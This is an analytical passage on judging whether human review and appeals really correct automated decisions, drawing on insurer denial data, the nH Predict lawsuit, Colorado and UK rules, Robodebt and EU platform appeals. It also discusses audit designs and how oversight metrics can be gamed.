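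In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or just under 6%. If the audit's 13% rate of wrong denials also held that year, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong denials, even assuming every reversal was deserved.

Some of the errors came from the insurers' rules and software. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rule on walkers had no such restriction. Testing reviewers against the insurer's own rules would have missed this error, because a reviewer who followed those rules would still have denied the request. The investigators' request for data led another insurer to discover that its software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider. The insurer said the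 same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, said the audit gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That figure and the audit's 13% can both be right. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, about one request in 150 ends in a wrong denial. That rate fairly describes the whole system, but a patient who has just been denied needs to know the 13%.

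The estimate is now old, and the HHS Office of Inspector General lists its three recommendations, including clearer guidance on insurers' own criteria, as implemented between September 2023 and July 2025. At the time of the 2022 report, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, was already reviewing samples of denials in its annual audits but did not calculate what share were wrong. Insurers' internal audits can also leave this out. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the company's latest review examined how it develops its medical policies but not how it applies them.

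Wrong approvals need an audit even more, because the people who benefit from them have little reason to appeal. In the benefits office, reviewers wrongly granted 10 claims and the appeal panel wrongly granted another 4. Next month's appeals will include none of these, and no mistakes from the 9,000 claims the system recommended granting. If auditors reread 300 of those 9,000 claims, chosen at random, and found no errors, the office could be reasonably confident that fewer than about 1% were wrong. That could still mean up to 90 wrong payments a month, some of which claimants might later have to repay.

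### Prior authorization figures for 2024 and 2025

The largest public collection of appeal figures comes from American insurers. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals, 380,000 successes and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

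For 2025, federal rules required insurers in several programmes to publish some of their prior authorization results for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gathered the figures from the largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (privately run plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) and the ACA Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

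| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Medicaid managed care, 2025 | ACA Marketplace, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Overturn rate | 80.7%, including partial successes | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Lowest rate at an insurer | 51% (Kaiser Permanente) | 40% (Kaiser Permanente) | 22% (CVS) | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation) |
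| Highest rate at an insurer | 95.5% (Centene) | Over 90% (Centene) | 81% (UnitedHealth) | 54% (Centene) |

The figures for 2025 cover only standard, non-urgent requests.

The two Medicare Advantage columns are not directly comparable, so the difference between 80.7% and 67% does not show that the overturn rate fell. The 2024 figure comes from data that insurers must submit to CMS. It also covers urgent requests and counts partly successful appeals. The 2025 figure comes from the websites of six large insurers with 69% of enrolment. It should also include appeals to outside bodies, but CMS seems to have clarified this only in early 2026, so insurers may have counted differently.

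KFF also averaged the 2025 figures by enrolment instead of by the number of appeals. If one insurer overturned 90% of 900 appealed denials and another with the same number of members overturned 40% of 100, their combined overturn rate would be 85%, but the average weighted by enrolment would be 65%. The change in weighting may have had a similar effect on KFF's figures. In 2024 people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so its low overturn rate had little effect on a total that counted every appeal equally. Weighting by enrolment gives that rate much more influence.

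Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. When the benefits office shortened its form, the extra appeals were mostly weak and its overturn rate fell. The extra Medicare Advantage appeals seem to have been about as strong as the earlier ones, which suggests that patients could win many more, though not necessarily 80% of the 3.6 million denials.

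### Why so many denials fall on appeal

A high overturn rate may mean the insurer should have approved the requests at the start. Centene fits this explanation, because in 2024 it had the highest overturn rate and the second-highest denial rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers.

The original request may also have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal. In *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026), an executive at an Illinois medical practice estimates that about 60% of the appeals it won involved administrative problems, such as missing records, rather than disagreements about medical need. Sometimes the insurer is at fault for these problems. The inspector general's audit found insurers that had asked for records they already held, including one that denied a bladder treatment because of a missing history that was actually in the file. An insurer that recorded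 why each appeal succeeded could separate its own mistakes from the doctor's.

Another explanation is that the programmes handle appeals differently. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the ACA Marketplace have no automatic external medical review. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may look harder at an appeal when they know somebody else will check it. That may explain part of the gap between 67% and the two lower rates, but it cannot explain why UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, where there is no automatic check, or why Kaiser overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage.

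Overturn rates also depend on the mix of treatments. In government-run traditional Medicare, patients and suppliers appealed 19.6% of prior authorization denials for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment and supplies, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of those appeals. An insurer that handled more equipment requests could therefore have a higher overturn rate without making worse decisions. The 2025 figures have no breakdown by treatment, so nobody can use them to test this.

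Potter recounts a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 figures for five big insurers: Aetna, Centene, Elevance, Humana and UnitedHealth. The companies denied more than 10% of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and ACA plans. Patients who appealed won about half the time, and in some plans nine times out of ten. Potter, a critic of the industry, says that at least 50% of the care insurers avoid paying for is medically necessary, but the figures don't support that, because the overturn rate covers only the denials people appealed. The inspector general's rate for all denials was much lower, at 13%, although it comes from an earlier year and from Medicare Advantage alone.

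### What insurers have to publish

The federal rules require insurers to report percentages but not the counts behind them. An overturn rate of 90% could mean 9 wins in 10 appeals or 9,000 in 10,000. KFF points out that 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. Without the number of appeals and denials, readers also can't calculate the appeal rate, which they need to judge how selective the appeals are. The rules don't require insurers to give the reasons for reversals either.

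The rules are improving slowly. In July 2026 CMS told insurers that it expects future reports to include the underlying numbers, but it did not require this. A proposed rule would require these numbers, standardise how insurers calculate each percentage, and add the number of requests still denied after appeal. It would still not require results by type of treatment. A separate Medicare Advantage pilot collects these results from insurers that volunteer, and the administration has indicated that it will require more detailed reporting from the 2027 plan year.

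KFF also mentions bills in Congress that would penalise insurers when appeals overturn too many of their denials. This could encourage insurers to decide more carefully at the start, but an insurer could also lower its overturn rate by rejecting good appeals. If the benefits office's panel turned down 30 of the 54 deserving winners, the overturn rate would fall from 62% to 30%, and the panel would correct only 24 wrong refusals. The rate after the shorter form was similar, at 32%, but the panel corrected 108 wrong refusals. A penalty based on random audits of all denials would be harder to avoid by rejecting good appeals.

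### AI-assisted denials and the nH Predict lawsuit

None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from those that didn't. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that 84% of 93 large health insurers surveyed in 2024 used AI for some purpose, but that could include work unrelated to denials. It also cites studies that found overturn rates as high as 82% in Medicare Advantage even before AI, so a high rate is not evidence that AI caused the denials.

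In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) call for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims. A bill in Congress would provide some of this by requiring Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. To help readers judge human control, the reports would also need to show what the AI recommended, whether a person changed it and what happened on appeal.

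A Medicare pilot that began in January 2026 could offer a clearer view, because AI vendors screen requests for a fixed list of treatments in six states. So far, information has been hard to get. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that it took a lawsuit to reveal that the pilot had produced 5,944 denials. Only an audit of a random sample would show how many of the denials were wrong.

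AI is also changing who appeals. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes tools that write appeal letters from a patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. These tools could lower the overturn rate if they bring in more weak cases by making it easier to appeal, as the short form did, or raise it if they mainly help people present strong cases better. Either change could happen even if insurers' decisions stayed the same.

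Appeal figures are central to the public argument over nH Predict, the tool whose predictions NaviHealth's case managers had to match closely. Patients suing NaviHealth's parent company, UnitedHealth, allege that more than 90% of appealed claim denials were reversed, as were more than 80% of appealed prior authorization denials. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) recounts that UnitedHealth disputes them and denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to produce internal documents on how it developed and used the tool.

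Even if the alleged 90% is accurate, it covers only denials that patients appealed, so it is not the tool's error rate. If one patient in ten appealed and nine in ten of those appeals deserved to succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. Some reversals might also have followed new medical records that neither the tool nor the physician had seen. To find out how often denials based on the tool were wrong, someone would have to identify the denials its prediction influenced, then have independent physicians review a random sample of them, including some that were never appealed.

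## Whether appeals are independent and change the system

The benefits office's appeal panel overturns 58 refusals a month. Those reversals are evidence of human control only if the panel looked at each case afresh and its decisions had consequences. A panel that mostly repeats the first reviewer's reasoning adds little, and so does a reversal that arrives after the claimant has lost their home. Even if the panel does excellent work, the system may keep refusing people for the same bad reason every month.

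Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, argues that someone harmed by a wrong automated decision must be able to learn the reason, complain, get a correction and, if necessary, receive compensation. Ahn also counts preventing a recurrence as part of justice. The paper is conceptual and has no data. Its distinction between correcting a decision and preventing a recurrence is still useful, because a claimant can pursue their own correction but cannot make the office fix its system.

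### Testing whether the second look is separate

It is easiest to check whether a different person hears the appeal. In a team of five, that person may not be very independent, because they have the same manager and targets as the first decision-maker, and perhaps the same habit of trusting the system. The office should therefore record who heard each appeal, who manages that person, and whether they also sign first decisions.

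Independence also depends on what the appeal panel sees. The office can easily hide the AI system's score and the first reviewer's reasons, but the outcome is harder to hide because people appeal only against refusals. To disguise it, the office can mix some granted claims in with the appeals, present all the evidence in the same format, and have the panel record a provisional view before it reads the appeal itself.

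To test whether the score and reasons behind a refusal influence the appeal panel, the office could hide them from the panel in a random half of appeals. The office hears 564 appeals in six months. If the panel overturns 62% of refusals when it can see the score and reasons and 74% when it can't, the gap of 12 percentage points is larger than the margin of error of about 8. This would show that seeing them influences the panel's decisions, but not which half of the appeals the panel judged better.

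To check its appeal panel's decisions, the office needs an outside panel, perhaps of retired tribunal members, to decide a random sample of the same appeals on the same evidence. Counting how often the two panels agree can be misleading. With the one-page appeal form, the office heard 470 appeals, 350 of them from people it had rightly refused. A reviewer who rejected every appeal unread would therefore agree with a perfect outside panel in 74% of cases. The office's real panel would agree in 89%, which doesn't seem much better.

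Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each allowed its usual share of appeals but picked them at random. The reviewer who rejects everything scores 0, and the real panel scores about 0.73. The office should also report how many rejected appeals the outside panel would have allowed. For the real panel, this is 12 of 321 (4%), and for the reviewer who rejects everything, it is 120 of 470 (26%).

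### Colorado's ban on AI assistance

A second reviewer who asks an AI system to summarise the file may get a summary that omits the same hospital letter the first system ignored. Colorado has addressed this risk by banning AI assistance in the review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft states that "ADMT [automated decision-making technology] may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review". Staney quotes the words "may not assist" from the rules adopted in November, so the ban remained after the autumn revisions.

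Its scope is less clear. A tool that summarises a claimant's file or suggests an outcome probably falls within it, because the tool processes personal data and guides the decision. A search box that finds the word "hospital" in a scanned letter is harder to classify.

The draft also provided for reviews in which the reviewer examines the AI system itself. In one example, a system predicts that a tenant won't pay rent, although the tenant has always paid on time and has no violations. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and audits the system. If the company can correct the fault, it may run the decision again. If it can't, the reviewer must judge the tenant's evidence from scratch. After a rerun, the corrected system's new output could settle the matter, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on the system's assistance. Presumably the human's contribution is to find the fault and check that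 the repair worked.

The ban also doesn't stop the original output from influencing the review. The draft's list of records includes the reviewer's access to the system's inputs and main factors, so the reviewer may know why the system recommended refusal. An office could comply fully and still have a panel that starts from the system's recommendation. It would need the experiment with hidden scores to find out whether its panel does this.

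The office can only partly measure compliance. It can switch off AI tools on the panel's accounts and log attempts to use them, but it can't see a reviewer typing the facts into a chatbot on their own phone. Interviews help a little, and so does reading the reasons, because the draft required them to be specific to the evidence, "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic".

The draft required a record of the primary evidence "available to the reviewer", so a complete file would be enough even if nobody opened it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the state in October 2026, called instead for records of what reviewers considered. It also called for reasons specific to each decision, arguing that people need to identify what may be wrong before they can object to it. The August draft already did some of this by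 requiring the organisation to say if missing information had led to the refusal and to name what it needed. But the organisation didn't have to accept the new evidence until the person asked for a human review.

### The ICO's draft guidance

In the UK, the person who hears a complaint may be the first to look at the case. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which a person can demand after a significant decision made solely by automated means. Claimants could demand human intervention from the benefits office if its reviewers' signatures didn't count as meaningful involvement.

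Under the draft, the intervention must include a review that could change the decision. The reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's limitations, and have access to all the data and original facts the system used. They should also consider any new evidence the person supplies. Organisations should record how the reviewer carried out the review.

Spot checks don't satisfy this duty either, because the person affected has to be the one who starts the review. The guidance doesn't require, as Colorado does, that the reviewer be someone who didn't make the original decision. A truly automated decision has no human decision-maker to exclude. But if an office's clerks had been signing decisions without reading them, a complaint could go back to the clerk who signed the original. It would be wise to send it to someone else.

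The ICO expects that people will often use a single complaint to put their side of the case, ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The organisation must act on the complaint without undue delay and within one month, or within three months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

The draft goes further than most rules on learning from complaints. Under it, organisations should monitor the outcomes of these reviews, and the ICO warns that frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system. Frequent changes are a sensible reason to investigate, but the share of decisions changed, like any overturn rate, is not the system's error rate.

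### Whether the claimant recovers what they lost

Time to correction should run from the wrong decision to the payment. Legal deadlines usually start when somebody complains, which is after the claimant's loss has begun. Suppose the office wrongly refuses a claim on day 0, the claimant appeals on day 40, the panel allows the appeal on day 70 and the money arrives on day 95. The office can truthfully report that the appeal took 30 days, even though the claimant waited 95 days for the money.

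The figure must also include people who have won their appeals but are still waiting to be paid. If the office counts only those it has paid, it leaves out the slowest cases, and its average improves just when its backlog is growing. It could report the share of all successful appellants paid within 30, 60 and 90 days of the original refusal, which it can calculate even when some have not yet been paid.

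Back payments may not cover the whole loss. A claimant who missed the rent may also owe late fees and interest on a loan, but if the office repays only the missed benefit, its accounts would still show full restitution. The office has to ask claimants about their other losses, which it could do in a short call to everyone who wins an appeal. The call could establish what the delay cost them, what the office has repaid, and whether they suffered any harm that money can't put right, such as an eviction or a missed course of treatment.

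Suspending the decision during the appeal can prevent some of this harm. Colorado's August draft required it "where possible". If the office has stopped an existing payment, it can resume paying until the panel decides. A new claimant has no payment to resume, so the office would have to make a provisional one, which claimants who lost their appeals might have to repay. With 94 appeals a month, of which 36 fail, provisional payments would be a real cost. The office could limit them to people who would otherwise lose their home or go without food or medicine, and report how many of those people it paid in time.

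### Whether the office finds the fault and the other people it affected

An appeal can succeed because the claimant brought new evidence, because the reviewer misread the file, or because the system applies a rule wrongly to everyone. Only the last necessarily calls for a change to the system. The panel also gets 4 of its 58 reversals wrong each month, so the office shouldn't rewrite a rule every time an appeal succeeds. It should record why each appeal succeeded and have someone decide whether other claimants could have the same problem.

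Suppose 40 of the 150 wrong refusals each month happen because the system ignores the exception for hospital stays. About 14 of those 40 claimants appeal and win.

| Months until the office fixes the fault | People wrongly refused | Corrected on appeal | Left without their money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 | 240 | 84 | 156 |
| 12 | 480 | 168 | 312 |

After a year, 168 appeals about hospital stays have succeeded. This is better evidence that the office has repeatedly ignored the same fault than that its safeguards work.

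The time to fix a fault should be measured from the first successful appeal that exposed it to the day a corrected system goes live. The measure should include faults that remain open, for the same reason as unpaid winners. A fault still counts as open after a promise from the supplier or a memo to reviewers about watching out for hospital letters.

The number of successful appeals is not enough to show whether the system is repeating an error. Fewer successful appeals about hospital stays may mean that the system has improved or that claimants have given up. After each update, the office can rerun the files from past successful appeals and count how many the system now decides correctly. Since a supplier might tune the system to those files, the office should also change some details, such as the length of the stay, and continue to reread a random sample of new refusals.

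If the office fixes the fault after six months, 156 people who never appealed are still without their money. A search for refusals that involved a gap in the work record and any mention of a hospital might find 120 of them, and the office might pay 110 of those. It would then have paid 110 out of 156, or 71%. The office would be tempted to report 110 out of 120, or 92%, but that leaves out the 36 people the search missed because their files never mentioned a hospital. The office can't identify those 36, but it would reach some of them by writing to everyone it refused over a gap in their work record.

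### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in this way on a national scale. The government began it in 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or similar proof, sometimes from years before, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

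But entitlement depended on what somebody earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The scheme could then demand that they repay benefits they had been entitled to.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department that ran the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an averaged income could not establish a debt. He made similar rulings in four more cases that year. These appeals would do well on any of the measures of independence, since an outsider with no stake in the scheme had re-examined the law and the evidence. The people who appealed also got a remedy, because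 the department had to recalculate their debts properly.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the department neither appealed against such rulings nor stopped using averages. Each ruling settled only the case being decided, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. An appeal would have gone to a higher division that did publish them. By not appealing, the department kept the legal question out of public view, whether or not it intended to.

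A department can reasonably think one tribunal member has misread the law, but it should then appeal, or at least get authoritative legal advice and act on it. This department had less excuse than most for treating the rulings as isolated opinions, because government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might be unlawful.

Correcting individual cases could even delay a general correction. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, leaving the court no debt to rule on. Deanna Amato's case went further, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that her debt was not valid. That month it also stopped raising debts from averages alone.

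That was 32 months after Carney's first ruling. People who had never appealed waited longer. In May 2020 the government announced it would refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A court settlement added A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the authorities pursued them for debts.

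No one was using those tribunal rulings to control the scheme. The cases alone would not have revealed this, because they showed independent people overruling a machine and the department complying. The commission recommended, among other things, publishing decisions at this level and setting up a system to identify those with wider significance. The benefits office could adopt a stricter version. Whenever a panel rejected a general rule, and not just its use in one case, a named manager would have 30 days to appeal or suspend the rule. The office would then publish how many rulings had passed the deadline without either step being taken.

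### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms handle appeals in far greater numbers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can complain to a platform that removed their post, suspended their account or left up a post they reported. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This rule is weaker than Colorado's because software may still sort the complaints and suggest answers.

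The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in this way since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Giving each complaint one minute of human attention would have taken about 1,600 people a full year. The largest platforms could afford that, but the totals don't show whether a person looked at each complaint.

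People can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost, and the body's fees must not depend on who wins. A body could still gain by ruling for users, since a reputation for doing so might attract more cases. According to the Commission, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Too few disputes get this far for the 52% to serve as an error rate for the platforms' internal reviews.

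Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. In its first transparency report, published in September 2025, it counted nearly 10,000 disputes and more than 1,500 decisions. Over three-quarters of the decisions went against the platform. Those decisions include defaults, in which the centre rules for the user because the platform didn't send the disputed content and the centre couldn't examine it.

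Defaults can change the result dramatically. If *d* is the share of cases decided by default and *r* is the share of examined cases in which the user wins, then

reported overturn rate = d + (1 − d) × r

In these invented examples, a body decides 1,000 cases, and users always win half of those it examines.

| Cases in which the platform sends the content | Wins by default | Wins after examination | Reported overturn rate |
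|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 450 | 55% |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 75% |
| 200 | 800 | 100 | 90% |

The reported rate climbs from 55% to 90% although the platform's moderation is equally good or bad throughout. What changes is its cooperation.

Leaving out the defaults doesn't solve the problem, because the platform controls which cases the body can examine. Suppose 500 of a platform's 1,000 decisions were wrong, and it sent the body only the 500 cases it was surest about, of which 150 were wrong. The error rate among examined cases would be 30%, while the true rate was 50%. An outsider could conclude only that between 15% and 65% of all the decisions were wrong, because nobody examined the other 500. A dispute body should therefore publish defaults separately for each platform. It could also ask users for their own copies of the content, though users with suspended accounts may no longer have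 them.

Winning may not change anything either, because these bodies can't force a platform to comply. The Act requires platforms to report the share of these decisions that they carry out, and this share matters more to a user than the overturn rate. Splitting it by type of decision would be useful, because a platform that didn't send a post for examination may not restore it either.

Even a platform that restores every post after an appeal may not fix what caused the removals. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's moderation decisions, reported that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images. Software then removed every copy users posted. Of these users, 215 appealed and 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. An alert after the tenth successful appeal about the same image would have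 exposed the mistake much sooner.

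## Combining the measures into a judgement

Assessors tend to see appeal figures first because organisations usually have them ready, but these figures are the easiest to misread. It is better to begin with checks that take little effort and can settle the matter by themselves, and to leave the appeal figures until there is other evidence of what they miss.

### An order of work

In the benefits office, the assessor could proceed as follows:

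1. Check whether review is possible in the time available, by dividing the reviewers' hours by the number of claims. This takes an afternoon.
2. Test the power to override in a copy of the system, follow the change through to the letter, and read the reviewers' performance targets. This takes a few days.
3. Reconstruct 100 past decisions from the records, which takes a week or two.
4. Run seeded cases, both wrong and correct, for about three months.
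5. Audit a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.
6. Read the appeal data alongside the audit.

If reviewers have too little time, the assessment can end on the first afternoon. The reviewers have 3.6 minutes per claim and need 15, so the office cannot truthfully say that a person reviews every claim, even if they do well on seeded cases. The office could make a narrower statement, such as that a person reads every recommended refusal, which would take 250 of the reviewers' 600 hours. The assessor would then test that statement.

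If overrides never change the letter sent to the claimant, human control is also not real, however good the reviewers are at spotting errors. A penalty for overriding is less conclusive, because some reviewers will override anyway, so the assessor should still measure how many do.

If records are missing, the office can't prove its reviews took place. It may lose in court for that reason, as Uber did, but the reviews may still have been real. If reviewers change planted wrong refusals no more often than planted correct ones, their judgement adds nothing, even if an appeal panel later overturns many refusals. Appeal data can't show that human control is real or that it isn't.

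Ahn proposes a similar rule for judging AI systems in general, excluding any use that fails a minimum constraint before comparing the remaining options on performance. Under such a rule, an office could not make up for a broken override button with faster payments.

The assessor should write down the pass marks before seeing any results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can later defend whatever it did as the best possible option. The benefits office might commit to catching at least 60% of planted wrong refusals while overturning no more than 5% of correct ones. Choosing those numbers is a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

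### What happened to the 200 wrong refusals

The results are most useful when the office combines them into one account of what happened to the month's 200 wrong refusals.

| What happened | Wrong refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer stopped it before the letter went out | 50 | 25% |
| The claimant appealed and won | 54 | 27% |
| The claimant appealed without success | 6 | 3% |
| The claimant never appealed | 90 | 45% |

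People corrected 104 of the errors, and 96 claimants never got their money. The same result comes from a short formula:

uncorrected errors = *W* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*)

*W* is the number of wrong recommendations, *d* is the detection rate, and *c* is the share of the remaining errors that appeals correct. Here that is 200 × 0.75 × 0.64 = 96.

Neither of the usual percentages would show this. The override rate is 6%, but it was also 6% at Office B, where reviewers chose at random which refusals to override. If appeals worked equally well there, about 120 errors would remain. The overturn rate fell from 62% to 32% when the office introduced a shorter appeal form, even though the number of uncorrected errors also fell, from 96 to 42.

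The formula also helps the office choose between remedies. Doubling the detection rate to 50% would leave 64 uncorrected errors, and halving the system's errors would leave 48. The short form would leave the fewest, but it adds to the panel's work and mistakes. Claimants who win on appeal have also still gone weeks without money.

The office can estimate all of this without knowing in advance which refusals are wrong. The 1,000 recommended refusals consist of 60 that reviewers changed, 94 that claimants appealed and 846 that nobody appealed. Experienced staff could reread all the overrides, all the appeals and 200 of the unappealed refusals in almost 90 hours. If the office does this once a quarter, the time equals about 5% of the reviewers' working time.

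Because the audit covers only a sample of the unappealed refusals, the estimate of 96 could be about 30 too high or too low. Finding errors caused by missing documents would require contacting claimants, at extra cost. The office should pay the roughly 21 people whose wrong refusals the audit uncovers. It should also publish the wrong grants, including 10 by reviewers and 4 by the appeal panel.

### Patterns with more than one explanation

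Even several measures together can fit both a good office and a bad one.

| Pattern | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides and few appeals | The system is accurate | Reviewers are passive and claimants don't know they can appeal | Audit a random sample of unappealed refusals |
| Few overrides, but many successful appeals | Claimants bring evidence that reviewers never had | Reviewers miss errors that are visible in the file | Reread the successful appeals using only the original file |
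| Many overrides and few successful appeals | Reviewers catch the errors first | Reviewers override at random and the panel rejects good appeals | Reread the overrides, and give an outside panel some rejected appeals |
| Short reviews and a high detection rate on seeded cases | Reviewers are fast and skilled | Reviewers recognise the planted cases | Ask reviewers to pick out the planted cases afterwards |
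| A high detection rate on seeded cases, but many errors in the audit | The system makes so many errors that even good reviewers miss a lot | The planted errors are easier than the real ones | Plant copies of the errors that the audit found |
| A falling overturn rate | First decisions have improved | The panel has become stricter, or the office concedes strong appeals early | Repeat the audit by the same method, and count concessions |
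| Fewer overrides after an update | The new version makes fewer errors | Reviewers have started to trust it too much | Compare error rates in the old and new versions, and repeat the seeded cases |

Both explanations can be partly true. An update might halve the errors and also make reviewers less careful, in which case the audit results would improve while the detection rate fell. The office would then have fewer wrong refusals this month but less protection against the next bad update.

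### When a measure becomes a target

People who wanted to challenge a British benefits decision first had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. In 2017 a freedom-of-information reply revealed that a performance indicator for this step was that "80 per cent of the original decisions are to be upheld", according to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target'*. *‘Outrageous interference’ with rule of law* (Bloomer, 2017) reported that staff had upheld 87.5% in the year to March 2017.

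The government denied that this was a target. In *Social Security Benefits*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister (Newton, 2017) said the department used the figure only to spot areas where first decisions might not be good enough. The department dropped it soon afterwards, following concerns from the Work and Pensions Committee of MPs. The committee said in *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* that it had heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reconsiderations that rubber-stamped the original decision.

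The minister's explanation is reasonable, since better first decisions would raise the share upheld. But staff who hear challenges can also raise it by rejecting more of them, and the percentage doesn't show which has happened. An office that wants to use such a figure should withhold it from the people who decide the challenges, and have outsiders review a sample of the challenges they reject.

Other measures are just as easy to game. An override quota encourages random reversals, so the office should abolish it and have experienced staff check whether the overrides were right. Reviewers may meet a minimum review time by leaving files open. The office can detect this by comparing review times for easy and hard claims, and by checking whether the detection rate rises with the extra time. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets create the opposite pressure by rewarding staff for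 accepting the AI system's outputs quickly.

If an office settles strong appeals early to lower its overturn rate, counting each settlement as a successful appeal removes the advantage.

Making appeals harder does more damage. If a longer form halved the number of appeals, the benefits office's appeal rate would fall from 10% to 5%, which managers could present as claimant satisfaction, but the number of uncorrected errors would rise from 96 to 123. A random audit would reveal the problem, because the share of wrong decisions among unappealed refusals would rise from about 11% to 13%. An extra stage before an appeal needs the same check. Benefits and Work's *DWP staff expected to turn down 80% of mandatory reconsiderations* reports that the department expected mandatory reconsideration to improve decisions and spare people an appeal, while sceptics saw it as a deliberate hurdle. Auditing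 the cases of people who gave up after this stage would help show which view was right.

### Who should measure, and how often

Audits can be gamed too. The United States has long measured errors in SNAP, its food assistance programme for people on low incomes. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture rechecks about half of them, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. Most organisations do much less to check their decisions about individuals.

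Even so, USDA's inspector general once concluded that nobody could have confidence in the reported error rate. In all eight states its auditors visited, private consultants or state review committees had worked to mitigate the errors reviewers found in individual cases, when they should have been improving decisions. The official rate therefore tended to be too low. A later USDA rulemaking notice, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, reports that 42 of 53 state agencies had underreported errors. The inspector general recommended that the government consider replacing the two tiers with a single review by the federal agency or a third party.

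A second check is weak if the organisation under examination can tidy up the case files first. In the benefits office, an outsider should draw the sample and copy the files before anyone there learns which cases were chosen. The office's experienced staff could do most of the rereading, provided the outsider repeats some of it and reports the disagreements.

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether each system update or change of staff should trigger one. The office could check the available time every month and audit refusals every quarter. It could repeat the override test and the seeded cases after any major change to the system, the caseload or the team. If the supplier updates the system every week, the office could automatically rerun a fixed set of old files after each update, and bring in the reviewers only when many recommendations change.

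### What to publish

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 140 of the office's 940 refusals go to claimants who need an interpreter, and 56 of those are wrong. The error rate for this group is 40%, compared with 12% for everyone else and 16% overall. The office should publish error rates by reason for refusal and, where the law allows it to hold the data, by disability, language, ethnicity, sex and age.

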